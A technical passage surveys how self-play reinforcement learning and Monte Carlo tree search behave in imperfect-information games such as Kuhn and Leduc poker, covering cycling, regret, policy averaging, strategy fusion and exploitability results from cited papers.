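If learning converges, it converges to a *quantal response equilibrium*. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a Nash equilibrium in which soft best responses replace exact ones, so better actions get more probability, but not all of it. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) finds that a positive temperature leaves a bias that more training does not remove. A softmax gives every action some probability, whereas a Nash equilibrium may require that some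 actions never be played. In the paper's example, each player has three actions, and a very large payoff depends on one combination of the two players' actions. At the Nash equilibrium, each player avoids one action entirely.

In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with a king is worth 3 chips more than folding. At a temperature of 1 chip, a softmax player still folds the king about 5% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes this mistake much rarer and brings the quantal response equilibrium closer to a Nash equilibrium, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the value estimates. At a temperature of 0.01, an error of 0.05 chips turns an even split between two actions into odds of about 148 to 1. A softmax can reduce exploitability considerably, but its temperature has to be high enough for stable learning and low enough for accurate play.

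### DQN and its average policy in Leduc poker

A greedy learner could also mix over time. If it bluffed with every jack during a third of its training and never during the rest, its average policy would bluff at the right frequency, even though its policy at any moment was deterministic. *Fictitious play*, a procedure from the 1950s, relies on this kind of averaging. Each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour, and in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. DQN is somewhat similar, because its replay buffer contains hands against past versions of the opponent.

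Heinrich and Silver tested whether DQN's average policy would approach equilibrium in Leduc poker. They trained a separate network to reproduce the average frequencies of the agent's actions throughout training. This network did not affect how the agent played.

They tried learning rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, initial exploration rates of 0.06 and 0.12, and two kinds of memory, one holding the latest two million decisions and the other a random sample of two million from all of training. The best of these twelve combinations used a learning rate of 0.1, an initial exploration rate of 0.12 and the memory of recent decisions. Even with these settings, the greedy policy was highly exploitable, and the average policy did not approach equilibrium either. Their own method, neural fictitious self-play, which a later section covers, did approach equilibrium in the same game.

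Heinrich and Silver attribute DQN's failure to the hands it learns from. The agents generate all their experience with their current ε-greedy policies, so consecutive hands are strongly correlated and cover a narrow set of situations. When the greedy choice changes, the data changes abruptly. In Heinrich and Silver's own method, the agents play most hands with a slowly changing average policy, so the networks' training data changes more gradually.

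The experiment supports this diagnosis but does not separate it from other possible causes. Heinrich and Silver ran DQN as a special case of their own method by changing the share of games in which an agent plays greedily. With a share of 10%, their method approached equilibrium. At 50%, progress levelled off, and at 100%, which is DQN, the average policy did not approach equilibrium. However, changing the share also changes the opponent that each agent learns to beat. At 10%, the opponent mostly plays its slowly changing average policy, while at 100% it plays its current greedy policy. Heinrich and Silver suspect that the plateau at 50% comes from an instability in fictitious play, not from narrow data.

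Their appendix avoids the data problem by computing best responses exactly, without networks or sampled hands. When each player replied to the opponent's latest policy, play did not generally converge in games with hidden information, although the same procedure does converge in finite two-player zero-sum games without it. Adding random errors to the best responses made the results worse, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried. Always replying to the latest opponent can therefore prevent convergence even when a learner has complete information about every situation. Narrow experience probably contributes to DQN's failure but doesn't fully explain it.

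### Situations that self-play leaves untested

In Kuhn poker, a player can learn an exploitable strategy from narrow experience. Suppose the first player has settled on checking with every card, which is among the three best deterministic policies. It now bets only when it explores, and it explores without regard to its card. When the second player holds a queen and faces a bet, the first player is therefore equally likely to hold a jack or a king. Calling is worth 0 on average and folding is worth −1, so the second player learns to call every time. That is correct for the training hands, but an opponent who bets only with kings will win two chips from each of these calls, instead of the one it would win from a fold.

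In larger games, greedy play makes rare situations even rarer. Suppose a line of play requires two specific non-greedy actions, each chosen from three legal actions. With an exploration rate of 0.06, each happens 2% of the time, so both happen about once in 2,500 hands, even before accounting for the chance of being dealt the right cards. Three such actions happen together about once in 125,000 hands.

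Longer training may not fill these gaps, because exploration usually decreases during training. Heinrich and Silver reduced it in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of iterations. The chance of exploring two particular actions in the same hand then falls in proportion to 1/n, so the expected number of such hands grows only logarithmically with n. For three actions, the expected number stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, unless the greedy policy itself starts to choose one of them. A network still estimates values for these situations by generalizing from others, but it has few or no results to correct those estimates.

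A best response steers play to wherever the policy loses the most, which may well be a part of the game the learner has seldom visited.

When a single agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, data that covers the optimal policy can be enough. Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that data covering equilibrium play is not enough in a two-player zero-sum game. The data must also cover what happens when either player departs from equilibrium in any way while the other sticks to it.

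Their proof uses two games in which each player has two actions. The entries are the first player's winnings, which the second player tries to minimize.

| First player's action, second player's action | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2, 1 (not in the data) | 0 | 1 |

Both players should choose action 1 in game A and action 2 in game B. The games differ only in the missing combination, so a learner can't tell them apart however much data it has on the other three. Whatever policies it chooses will have a NashConv of at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

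A self-play learner generates its own data, so the theorem doesn't prove that the learner must fail, but it does show what the data has to include. A learner that always plays a copy of itself sees only the departures that the copy tries, and the copy has no special tendency to try the damaging ones.

This weakness can also appear in games without hidden information. Anderson and colleagues warn that in complex games Q-learning has to stop before it has explored every state, so the final policy may not guarantee the result its values imply. They propose using a given set of opponent policies to choose training situations. This can secure a guarantee against those opponents, but not necessarily against a new one.

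*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes programs that researchers trained to beat KataGo, a leading program for Go, a game in which both players see the whole board. The programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by leading it into positions where it made serious blunders, but human amateurs beat them easily.

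## Actor-critic methods: why self-play can circle around the equilibrium

Actor-critic methods output probabilities, so the limit of 167 mbb/h on deterministic pairs in Kuhn poker does not apply to them. They can still end up highly exploitable, because each player learns to beat an opponent who is also changing.

### The policy-gradient update and the critic's role

A2C and PPO are *policy-gradient* methods. The actor has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a network, and these determine the probability π(a | s; θ) of each action a in each information state s. Training moves θ in the direction that raises the player's average winnings J fastest. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for that direction:

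∇J = average over hands of Σ A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

The sum runs over the player's decisions in a hand. The term ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. The *advantage* A(s, a) is the value of the action minus the player's average winnings from that point. In each round of training, the program plays a batch of hands. It estimates the advantage at each decision by subtracting the critic's estimate from what the player went on to win. It then moves the actor's parameters along the gradient and the critic's estimates towards the observed results.

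Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bluffs with a jack 20% of the time, and the second player follows Kuhn's solution. Checking the jack always loses one chip, and betting it loses one chip on average, so an accurate critic values the jack at −1. A successful bluff wins one chip, for an advantage of +2, and a called bluff loses two, for an advantage of −1. With a softmax actor and a step size of 0.1, one successful bluff raises the bluffing probability from 20% to about 26%, and one failed bluff lowers it to about 18%. Bluffs fail twice as often as they succeed, so the upward and downward updates cancel on average. An actor-critic player can therefore stay at a mixed policy, which a greedy Q-learner cannot do.

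However, the pushes would also cancel if the first player bluffed 60% of the time, because a player's own winnings do not determine the right bluffing frequency.

Subtracting the critic's estimate removes a lot of noise without changing the average update. Without the subtraction, every checked jack would count as −1 and push the player away from checking, and only a long run of other hands would cancel the push. Some noise remains even with a perfect critic. Fan and Farina note that in single-agent problems, a policy's randomness mostly serves exploration and fades with training, but at a mixed equilibrium the policy must remain random. In matching pennies, heads and tails are both worth exactly zero at equilibrium, yet a common advantage estimator gives +1 or −1 every time, depending on the other player's coin.

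Noise makes the policy jitter, but the players would miss the equilibrium even if they knew every advantage exactly.

### Two learners in matching pennies

Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point to player 2 if they differ. Player 1 plays heads with probability 1/2 + x, and player 2 with probability 1/2 + y. Player 1's average winnings are then 4xy, player 2's are −4xy, and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0.

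The gradient of player 1's winnings with respect to x is 4y, and the gradient of player 2's with respect to y is −4x. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the result is

new x = x + 4ηy

new y = y − 4ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + 16η²)(x² + y²)

Every step takes the pair further from equilibrium, wherever it starts and however small η is. At η = 0.025, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so the distance doubles about every 139 steps. The pair also circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. When player 2 plays heads too often, player 1 shifts towards heads. Player 2 then shifts towards tails, player 1 follows, and the cycle repeats.

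The table shows how a pair of strategies changes when it starts close to equilibrium, with player 1 choosing heads 55% of the time and player 2 choosing heads 50% of the time. Exploitability is in points per game, with a maximum of 1.

| Steps | Player 1's chance of heads | Player 2's chance of heads | Exploitability of current policies | Exploitability of average policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
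| 0 | 55% | 50% | 0.05 | n/a |
| 100 | 43% | 54% | 0.11 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 56% | 38% | 0.18 | 0.007 |
| 300 | 51% | 72% | 0.23 | 0.009 |
| 400 | 29% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.014 |

After about 470 steps, player 1's chance of heads reaches zero. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the spiral stops widening, but the pair of strategies keeps circling near these limits. Its exploitability stays between about 0.5 and 0.75, so more training does not help and there is no good time to stop.

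Smaller steps make the spiral tighter. Each full turn takes the pair about 37% further out at η = 0.025, but only about 3% further at η = 0.0025. In the limit of infinitely small steps (continuous time), the distance stays constant and the pair circles forever. The outward drift also disappears if the players take turns updating, because x² + y² + 4ηxy then stays constant, but the pair still doesn't converge to equilibrium.

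The same algebra applies to Kuhn poker, where cards are hidden. Once both players have dropped their dominated choices, the winnings depend on the five probabilities j, q, k, b and c in the formula from the previous section. If both players take gradient steps in these probabilities simultaneously, the cross terms cancel again. Until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1, each step increases the squared distance to every equilibrium, unless the players are already at one.

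### Regret and the average policy

The last column of the table stays small because each player's total movement is proportional to the sum of the other's past biases. Each step changes x by 4ηy, so the total change in x is 4η times the sum of all past values of y. As long as x stays within its limits, that sum cannot grow much in either direction, so player 2's average over many steps must be close to even.

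The general version of this argument uses *regret*. After T rounds, player 1's regret is

R₁ = max over π′ of Σ u₁(π′, π₂ᵗ) − Σ u₁(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ)

where π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ are the policies in round t. Regret is how much more the player could have won by using the best single policy in every round, against the same sequence of opponents. A *no-regret* method keeps R₁/T from staying above zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

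Suppose both players use no-regret methods in a two-player zero-sum game, and add up their regrets. What one player actually won, the other lost, so the second sums cancel. Only the winnings of the two best fixed policies remain. Playing a fixed policy against each past opponent in turn earns the same on average as playing it against the opponent's average policy. Therefore

(R₁ + R₂) / T = max over π₁′ of u₁(π₁′, average π₂) + max over π₂′ of u₂(average π₁, π₂′)

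The right-hand side is the NashConv of the average policies. If both players' average regret goes to zero, the exploitability of their average policies does too. The proof works only because the players' actual winnings cancel, so it does not carry over to games that are not zero-sum.

The current policies don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can swing between extremes even when both players have no regret. The usual guarantees require step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, although *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves that the average can reach the exact equilibrium even with a fixed learning rate.

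### When the current policy cycles, diverges or becomes unpredictable

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies follow-the-regularized-leader, a large family of no-regret methods. Each player adds up what each action would have earned so far, then plays the mixture with the highest expected total after subtracting a penalty that is usually smaller for more even mixtures. One choice of penalty gives *multiplicative weights*, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of a step size times its total. In continuous time, average regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the opponent does.

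Even this regret bound does not make play settle down. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game with an *interior* equilibrium, where both players give every action some probability, play from almost every starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Their proof shows that the learning process preserves volume when measured in the players' running totals, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. It also shows that one quantity stays constant, as the distance does in matching pennies, which keeps the players from drifting to the limits.

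If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually stop using the actions that are not part of any equilibrium and keep circling among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no mixing.

Real programs learn in separate steps, which makes the problem worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that multiplicative weights moves away from an interior equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. Their result also covers players with different step sizes, step sizes that decrease over time, and other follow-the-regularized-leader methods. In matching pennies, the factor 1 + 16η² gets closer to 1 as the step size η shrinks but never falls below it, which suggests why smaller steps don't solve the problem.

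The policies can also be unpredictable. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) shows that multiplicative weights with a fixed step size is chaotic in zero-sum games, meaning that tiny differences in the players' running totals grow exponentially. With a step size of ε, the differences double within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². The theorem requires a small step size, at most 1/512 when each player has two actions, and applies only while no action's probability gets close to zero. It excludes only trivial games in which both players have an action that is always best. Two training runs that start almost identically could therefore finish with quite different policies, even without sampling noise.

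These three papers deal mainly with games in which each player makes a single choice. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extends the recurrence theorem to games with hidden information and several decisions. The extended theorem assumes continuous time, payoffs that depend on the players' policies only through the actions taken, and an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability in every information state. It applies mainly to two-player zero-sum games but also covers some games with more players.

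Kuhn poker violates the last assumption because no equilibrium player ever folds a king to a bet. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, although the calculation above showed the same circling once the dominated choices were gone. All of these proofs also assume that players know the exact payoffs of their actions, whereas A2C estimates them from sampled hands with a neural network. The proofs show that good incentives and accurate information don't guarantee convergence, but they can't be used to predict how exploitable a particular A2C agent will be.

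### Why it is hard to average policies in poker

If the average policy is good and the latest one isn't, we can keep the average instead. This takes one line of code in matching pennies, but for a neural network playing a game with several decisions, the two easiest ways of averaging both give the wrong policy.

Averaging the networks' weights does not average their outputs. For example, an actor might have a single parameter, the log-odds of heads. If the parameter is 0 in one policy and 4 in another, their chances of heads are 50% and 98%, which average to 74%. The average parameter is 2, which gives 88%. The problem is worse in larger networks, because two of them can compute the same policy with their hidden units in a different order, and averaging their weights can then destroy what both had learned. Perolat and colleagues call neural networks inherently difficult to average over time.

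Averaging the action probabilities separately in each information state is wrong for a different reason. Take two past policies for the first player in Kuhn poker holding a queen:

| | Bets the queen at once | Calls a bet after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90% | 90% |
| Policy B | 10% | 10% |
| Separate averages | 50% | 50% |
| Correct average | 50% | 18% |

Policy A rarely checks, so nine out of ten checks come from policy B, which usually folds. A player who uses each policy in half of the hands therefore calls only 18% of the time after checking. Averaging the probabilities at each decision separately combines policy B's frequent checking with policy A's frequent calling. The resulting player is unlike any the opponent faced in training, so the regret argument does not apply to it.

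Rudolph and colleagues describe the correct average as a procedure: pick one past policy at random before the game, then follow it to the end. An equivalent single policy weights each past policy by the player's own probability of reaching the information state:

average probability of a in s = Σ ρₖ(s) πₖ(a | s) / Σ ρₖ(s)

Here ρₖ(s) is the product of the probabilities that policy k gives to the player's own actions on the way to s. It does not include the probabilities of the cards or of the opponent's actions.

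A developer can follow the procedure exactly by saving many copies of the network during training and drawing one for each game. This takes storage, and a sparse set of copies may miss parts of the cycle. In a small game, the developer can also use the copies to test for circling. The training run was probably circling if their correct average is much less exploitable than the individual copies. PPO's fluctuating exploitability in the *BluffJAX* experiments is consistent with circling but could also come from sampling noise.

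### Actor-critic variants in Kuhn and Leduc poker

*Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) contains both a clear example of circling and an apparent exception to it. The paper compares A2C with three variants whose critics estimate the value of every action, not just of the information state. One variant, QPG, uses these values in an ordinary policy-gradient update over all the actions. The other two, RPG and RMPG, use only the positive advantages in their updates, by analogy with regret minimization.

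In matching pennies and two versions of rock-paper-scissors, RPG's current policy circled the equilibrium, while its average policy converged. In Kuhn and Leduc poker, however, the current policies approached equilibrium without averaging.

For the poker experiments, Srinivasan and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. They tried 16 to 512 critic updates for each actor update, batch sizes from 4 to 32, and entropy bonus coefficients from 0 to 0.2. In all the games, the best values were 128 critic updates, a batch size of 4 and an entropy coefficient of 0.1. Exploitability varied little across five random starting points, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

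In two-player Leduc, neural fictitious self-play improved faster at first, but the new variants eventually did about as well, although RMPG seemed to level off. All three variants converged much faster than A2C. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested the agents against near-equilibrium players computed with 500 iterations of counterfactual regret minimization. In these matches, QPG and RPG scored higher than A2C and eventually overtook neural fictitious self-play.

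A strategy that has "approached equilibrium" is still some distance from it. Two years later, Perolat and colleagues reported that the best algorithms in OpenSpiel reached a NashConv no lower than 0.2 in Leduc, which is an exploitability of 100 mbb/h. The best A2C agent that Schmid and colleagues found had a similar exploitability of 78 mbb/h.

Perolat and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus may explain why the current policies converged. Matching pennies makes this plausible. Near the equilibrium, an entropy bonus with coefficient κ adds a pull of about 4κx towards an even mix for player 1, and a similar pull for player 2. The squared distance then changes by a factor of

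(1 − 4κη)² + 16η²

per step. At η = 0.025, a coefficient just above 0.05 is enough to bring this below 1, and the outward spiral becomes an inward one. The number doesn't carry over to poker, where payoffs and step sizes differ, but a fairly modest bonus can evidently change the outcome from divergence to convergence.

In the poker experiments, the actor's learning rate also fell to zero over 20 million steps. That alone would stop any circling, though not necessarily at a good policy. The experiments did not isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, so it is a likely but unproven explanation.

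The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues published a proof that policy-gradient methods with tabular policies have vanishing average regret in two-player zero-sum games, but later corrected it. The corrected bound on total regret contains a term that can grow in proportion to the number of iterations, so the average regret may not vanish.

The problem is how policy gradients weight information states. Counterfactual regret minimization weights each one by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to it, as if the player had been trying to get there. A policy gradient also multiplies by the player's own probability of getting there, which changes during training. If the player rarely reaches an information state when its policy there is bad and often reaches it when its policy there is good, the weighted regret can be small even though the unweighted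 regret is large. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the proof but found a counterexample, a sequence of regrets that swings between positive and negative. They do not know how often such sequences occur in practice.

For plain policy gradients in games with several decisions, then, this theory does not guarantee that even the average policy converges.

### When policy gradients do converge

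Recent theory has concentrated on changing the update so that the latest policy converges without averaging. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) identifies two main approaches, optimism and regularization.

An *optimistic* method updates each player as if the opponent will keep moving in the same direction. In matching pennies, player 1 replaces y in the update with 2y minus the previous y, and player 2 does the same with x. At η = 0.025, this makes the squared distance from the equilibrium shrink by about 1% per step instead of growing by 1%. Optimistic methods also converge in games with hidden information, but the proofs often require such small step sizes that learning is slow. Larger steps can make the results worse, as earlier researchers found in Leduc poker.

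Regularization keeps pulling the policy towards a reference policy, as the entropy bonus does towards an even mix of actions. Despite its name, follow-the-regularized-leader lacks this lasting pull, because it subtracts its penalty once from the total payoff over all rounds and leaves the payoffs of each round unchanged.

Whether these methods are guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium depends on how the reference policy and the strength of the pull toward it change over time. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that regularized Nash dynamics, which periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference is guaranteed to converge only to a quantal response equilibrium. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds that such methods can also reach a Nash equilibrium if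 the pull gradually weakens or the reference slowly follows the current policy.

Most of these proofs treat a player's policy as one object for the whole game, such as a probability for each complete deterministic plan. But a network outputs separate probabilities in each information state, which is known as a *behavioural* strategy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have recently extended the convergence guarantees to behavioural strategies. Fan and Farina cite a proof by Liu and colleagues that regularized policy gradients come within any chosen distance of a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, in time polynomial in the number of states.

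Given these results, Garrido-Merchán is right that "naive" self-play, with a single network and no averaging, is unsound, but only if "naive" also means unregularized. He considers it a methodological error to report the final policy of such a run instead of the average, but the final policy can be a reasonable choice for A2C or PPO with a substantial entropy bonus. Many implementations include an entropy bonus by default, but Rudolph and colleagues observe that the coefficients used for single-agent problems are usually smaller than the ones that worked for magnetic mirror descent in these games. A developer who keeps the usual settings may therefore have too little regularization to stop the circling.

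## Information-set Monte Carlo tree search: what it repairs and what it leaves broken

Tree search avoids the cycles of a training run because it does not train a policy. The program chooses each move when it is due by simulating both players from the current position. But the simulated players also adapt to each other, and in a card game the program has to simulate positions it cannot see.

### Monte Carlo tree search and the UCT rule

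Monte Carlo tree search judges a move by playing out many simulated games and averaging the results. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has examined, which at first contains only the current one. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree, choosing for both players.
2. When it reaches a position with a move it has not tried there, it adds that move to the tree.
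3. It plays the rest of the game quickly, often with random moves.
4. It adds the result to the running average of every move it chose on the way down, counted from the viewpoint of the player who made the move.

The first step needs a rule for choosing moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed the most common one, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), in 2006. It picks the move with the highest score, where

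score(a) = v(a) + C √( ln n / n(a) )

Here v(a) is the average result of move a so far, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and n is the number of visits to the position. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried, and the constant C scales this bonus.

Suppose a position has had 100 visits. Betting has averaged +0.3 chips over 80 tries, and checking has averaged −0.1 over 20. With C = 1, the scores are 0.54 and 0.38, so the program bets again. With C = 2, they are 0.78 and 0.86, so it checks. The logarithm grows slowly, so a move that keeps doing badly gets a shrinking share of the simulations. This is the right behavior in two-player zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess. In those games, with a suitable constant, the chance of picking a worse move falls to zero as simulations accumulate.

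### Determinization and strategy fusion

A poker player does not know the current position, so the search has no single starting point. The simplest remedy is *determinization*. The program deals the hidden cards at random, searches as if all the cards lay face up, repeats this for other deals, and picks the move that does best across all the deals. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse note in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2012) that the bridge program GIB plays at the level of human experts using this method.

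A small card game shows what can go wrong. A card lies face down and is equally likely to be red or black. The player can take half a chip and stop, or agree to guess the colour. A player who agrees then names a colour, winning one chip if right and losing one if wrong. Guessing is worth zero on average, so the player should take the half chip.

In each search, a determinizing program deals a red or black card and finds that naming its colour wins a chip. Agreeing to guess therefore looks worth a chip in every search, so the program gives up half a chip for a gamble worth nothing. More samples do not help, because every sample contains the same mistake. Frank and Basin named this error *strategy fusion* in 1998. The search combines a separate strategy for each colour, which a player who cannot see the card cannot do. Frank and Basin also identified a second problem, non-locality, which the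 next section covers.

Determinization also removes any reason to hide information. In Kuhn poker, a determinizing program would never bluff with a jack, because in every deal the program searches, the simulated opponent can see the jack and calls. Betting then loses two chips, one more than checking. Russell and Norvig call the method "averaging over clairvoyance" because each search treats the hidden cards as visible.

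Even so, it works well in some games. Cowling and colleagues cite research by Long and others that relates its success to three features of a game: how much a player can still influence the result near the end, how strongly the game favours one side, and how fast hidden information comes out. Hidden information comes out steadily in bridge, where every trick reveals four cards, but it can stay hidden in poker, where a player can fold without showing any cards.

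### One tree for all the positions a player cannot tell apart

*Information-set Monte Carlo tree search* keeps the random deals but searches them all in one tree, where each node represents an information state instead of a true position. At the start of every simulation, the program draws hidden cards consistent with what it has seen. It then descends the tree with UCT, considering only moves that are legal with those cards, adds one new move, plays out the rest of the hand, and updates the averages. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

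In the guessing game, simulations with a red card and simulations with a black card now pass through the same point in the tree. Guessing either colour wins about half the time and loses the other half, so the average for each guess settles near zero. The value of agreeing to guess also settles near zero, so the program takes the half chip. The tree holds only one set of averages for the decision, so the search cannot plan a guess that depends on a colour the player does not know.

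Sharing a tree requires a change to UCT. An opponent's legal moves can depend on the hidden cards, so a move may be available in only one deal out of a hundred. The ordinary formula favors moves that have been tried rarely relative to n, the number of visits to the position, so the program would select such a move almost every time it was available. Cowling and colleagues therefore replace n with the number of visits in which the move was available.

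The repair is harder when players can also move in secret. Cowling and colleagues' first version gives each secret move its own branch, so the program still plans different replies to moves that it cannot tell apart. Their second version merges those branches, but then the tree doesn't record which secret move suits the opponent, so the simulated opponent picks one at random. The third builds a separate tree for each player from that player's own information states.

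They compared all three with determinization in a form of noughts and crosses on a 4 × 4 board, in which a player needs four in a row and cannot see the opponent's marks. Every program used 10,000 simulations per move. The version with separate trees did best. Ordinary determinization came second, ahead of both single-tree versions, even though they repair some of its flaws.

Results in other games were mixed. In a board game based on *The Lord of the Rings*, in which players hide the identities of their pieces, all three versions clearly beat determinization when playing the Dark side. The version with separate trees also won 30 of 64 games against intermediate and expert human players. In Dou Di Zhu, a three-player Chinese card game, the new search won 42.3% of games and determinization won 43.6%. The new search did better than determinization on deals where seeing the hidden cards would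 have helped, but slightly worse on the rest. Opponents have different moves in different deals, and a shared tree has to include them all. A thousand random deals produced about 1,500 different opening plays, while a single deal allowed about 88.

### Calling too often and never bluffing

These match results do not measure exploitability. Kuhn poker is small enough that, in some situations, we can work out what an information-set search would do with unlimited simulations.

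Suppose the second player holds a queen and faces a bet. A search that treats a jack and a king as equally likely estimates that calling is worth one chip more than folding, so it always calls. It ignores what the bet reveals about the opponent's card and makes the same mistake as the Q-learner whose opponent bet only when exploring.

Cowling and colleagues chose uniform draws because a perfect model of the opponent had brought only a small improvement in a simplified version of Dou Di Zhu. They expected inferences from such a model to matter little in their other games too, but they name poker as a game in which these inferences matter a great deal.

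Now suppose the second player holds a jack and the first player has checked. The program draws a new card for the opponent in every simulation, but its own card is always the jack. A simulated opponent with a queen cannot see the jack, but every bet it faces in this search comes from one, so its averages soon favour calling. Bluffing then loses two chips and checking loses one, so the program never bluffs. Although the shared tree stops the opponent from choosing by a card it cannot see, the opponent still adapts to the jack because the program holds it in every simulation.

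The policy of never bluffing with the jack and always calling with the queen is one of the second player's four deterministic policies from the Q-learning section. It loses 1/6 of a chip per hand to a best response. Extra simulations only make the search choose both mistakes more consistently. Cowling and colleagues report that their search seemed to mix its actions in preliminary tests on Kuhn poker. That is possible where two actions have nearly equal values, but here the values differ by a full chip in both cases.

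Sampling the hidden card with the correct probabilities would fix only part of this. Calling and folding with the queen would then have the same expected value against Kuhn's solution, and the search would have the same trouble with ties as Q-learning. The bluffing mistake needs a different change, because the simulated opponent has to face bets from hands that the program does not hold.

Searches at different decisions can also produce inconsistent plans. Suppose the program moves first, holds a queen and is deciding whether to check. In this search, simulated opponents learn to bet their kings after a check and have less reason to bet their jacks, so the plan may include folding the queen to some bets. The program checks, the opponent bets, and the program starts a new search. This search again draws jacks and kings equally often, and the program calls. It therefore chose to check by assuming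 a later policy that it does not follow.

### Why visit counts do not give the right mixture

Each action's share of the visits looks like a natural probability for playing it. For example, if the search tries betting in a third of its simulations, the player would bet a third of the time.

The UCT formula shows what these proportions measure. While the search is still using two actions, it keeps their scores roughly equal. If the better action has a share p of the n visits, the gap between their average values must be about

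C √( ln n / n ) × ( 1/√(1 − p) − 1/√p )

For a two-to-one split, the second factor is about 0.51. With C = 2, the gap is 0.084 chips after 1,000 simulations and 0.031 after 10,000. The split therefore depends on a tiny difference in value, on the constant, and on how long the search has run. None of these has much to do with the frequency that would deny the opponent a profitable reply. When the values are exactly equal, UCT divides its visits evenly, as does a softmax, which UCT resembles with a temperature that falls during the search.

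An experiment in Heinrich and Silver's 2015 paper, *Smooth UCT Search in Computer Poker*, separates this fault from the others. Every simulation starts at the beginning of the game with random cards for both players, and one search produces a policy for every information state. The opponent therefore faces every hand a player might hold, the betting determines how often each hidden card comes up, and no separate searches can contradict each other. The selection rule is the only obvious source of trouble left, yet in both Kuhn and Leduc poker UCT learned quickly at first and then moved away from equilibrium.

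Their alternative, Smooth UCT, borrows from fictitious play. At each decision in a simulation, the program uses the ordinary UCT rule with some probability and otherwise picks an action in proportion to its past visits. In the experiments, the probability of using UCT started at 0.9 and fell towards 0.1 as visits to the information state built up. The simulated players then mostly face each other's average behaviour, which changes slowly, instead of each other's latest UCT choice.

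In Kuhn poker, Heinrich and Silver ran UCT and Smooth UCT for 20 million simulated hands, repeated 50 times. After the first 600 hands, Smooth UCT was always closer to equilibrium than UCT. In Leduc, they ran 500 million hands and also tested outcome sampling, a version of counterfactual regret minimization that simulates one hand at a time. Smooth UCT learned as fast as UCT early on but kept improving. One form of outcome sampling overtook it after about 85 million hands, at an exploitability of 0.036. Heinrich and Silver add the two players' losses without halving them, so in the units used here that is 0.018 chips, or 18 mbb/h. Smooth UCT has no convergence proof, and Schmid and colleagues describe its convergence properties as unknown.

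Other selection rules do come with a proof of convergence, at least for some games. *Regret matching* adds up how much more each action would have won than the policy in use, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals for three actions are 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Another rule, Exp3, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated total reward. *Online Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, 2015) cites a 2013 proof by Lisý and others that tree search with rules of this kind converges to a Nash equilibrium in games with simultaneous moves, and experiments agree with this result.

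This is a serious objection to the claim that tree search cannot cope with hidden information. But in these games the players hide only their current moves, and everything is visible again once both have moved. There are no hidden cards to draw, no past bets to interpret, and no private hand for the simulated opponent to adapt to, so only the search's selection rule has to change. Lisý and colleagues show that better selection rules are not enough in a game like poker, where cards stay hidden for several decisions, because the right play at one point can depend on payoffs in a part of the game that the players have already left.

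### The Leduc results in full

Schmid and colleagues measured the exploitability of information-set search in Leduc with four numbers of simulations, seven exploration constants and three rules for choosing a move after the search. Each cell below shows exploitability in mbb/h for the three rules in this order: play each action in proportion to its visits / play the most visited action / play the action with the highest average value.

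| C | 10 simulations | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations | 10,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,168 / 2,449 / 2,173 | 1,489 / 1,509 / 1,333 | 1,323 / 1,218 / 1,177 | 1,348 / 948 / 1,134 |
| 2 | 2,058 / 2,408 / 2,341 | 1,404 / 1,587 / 1,395 | 1,069 / 1,212 / 864 | 911 / 877 / 763 |
| 5 | 1,902 / 2,615 / 2,517 | 1,239 / 1,145 / 1,094 | 699 / 778 / 681 | 516 / 582 / 538 |
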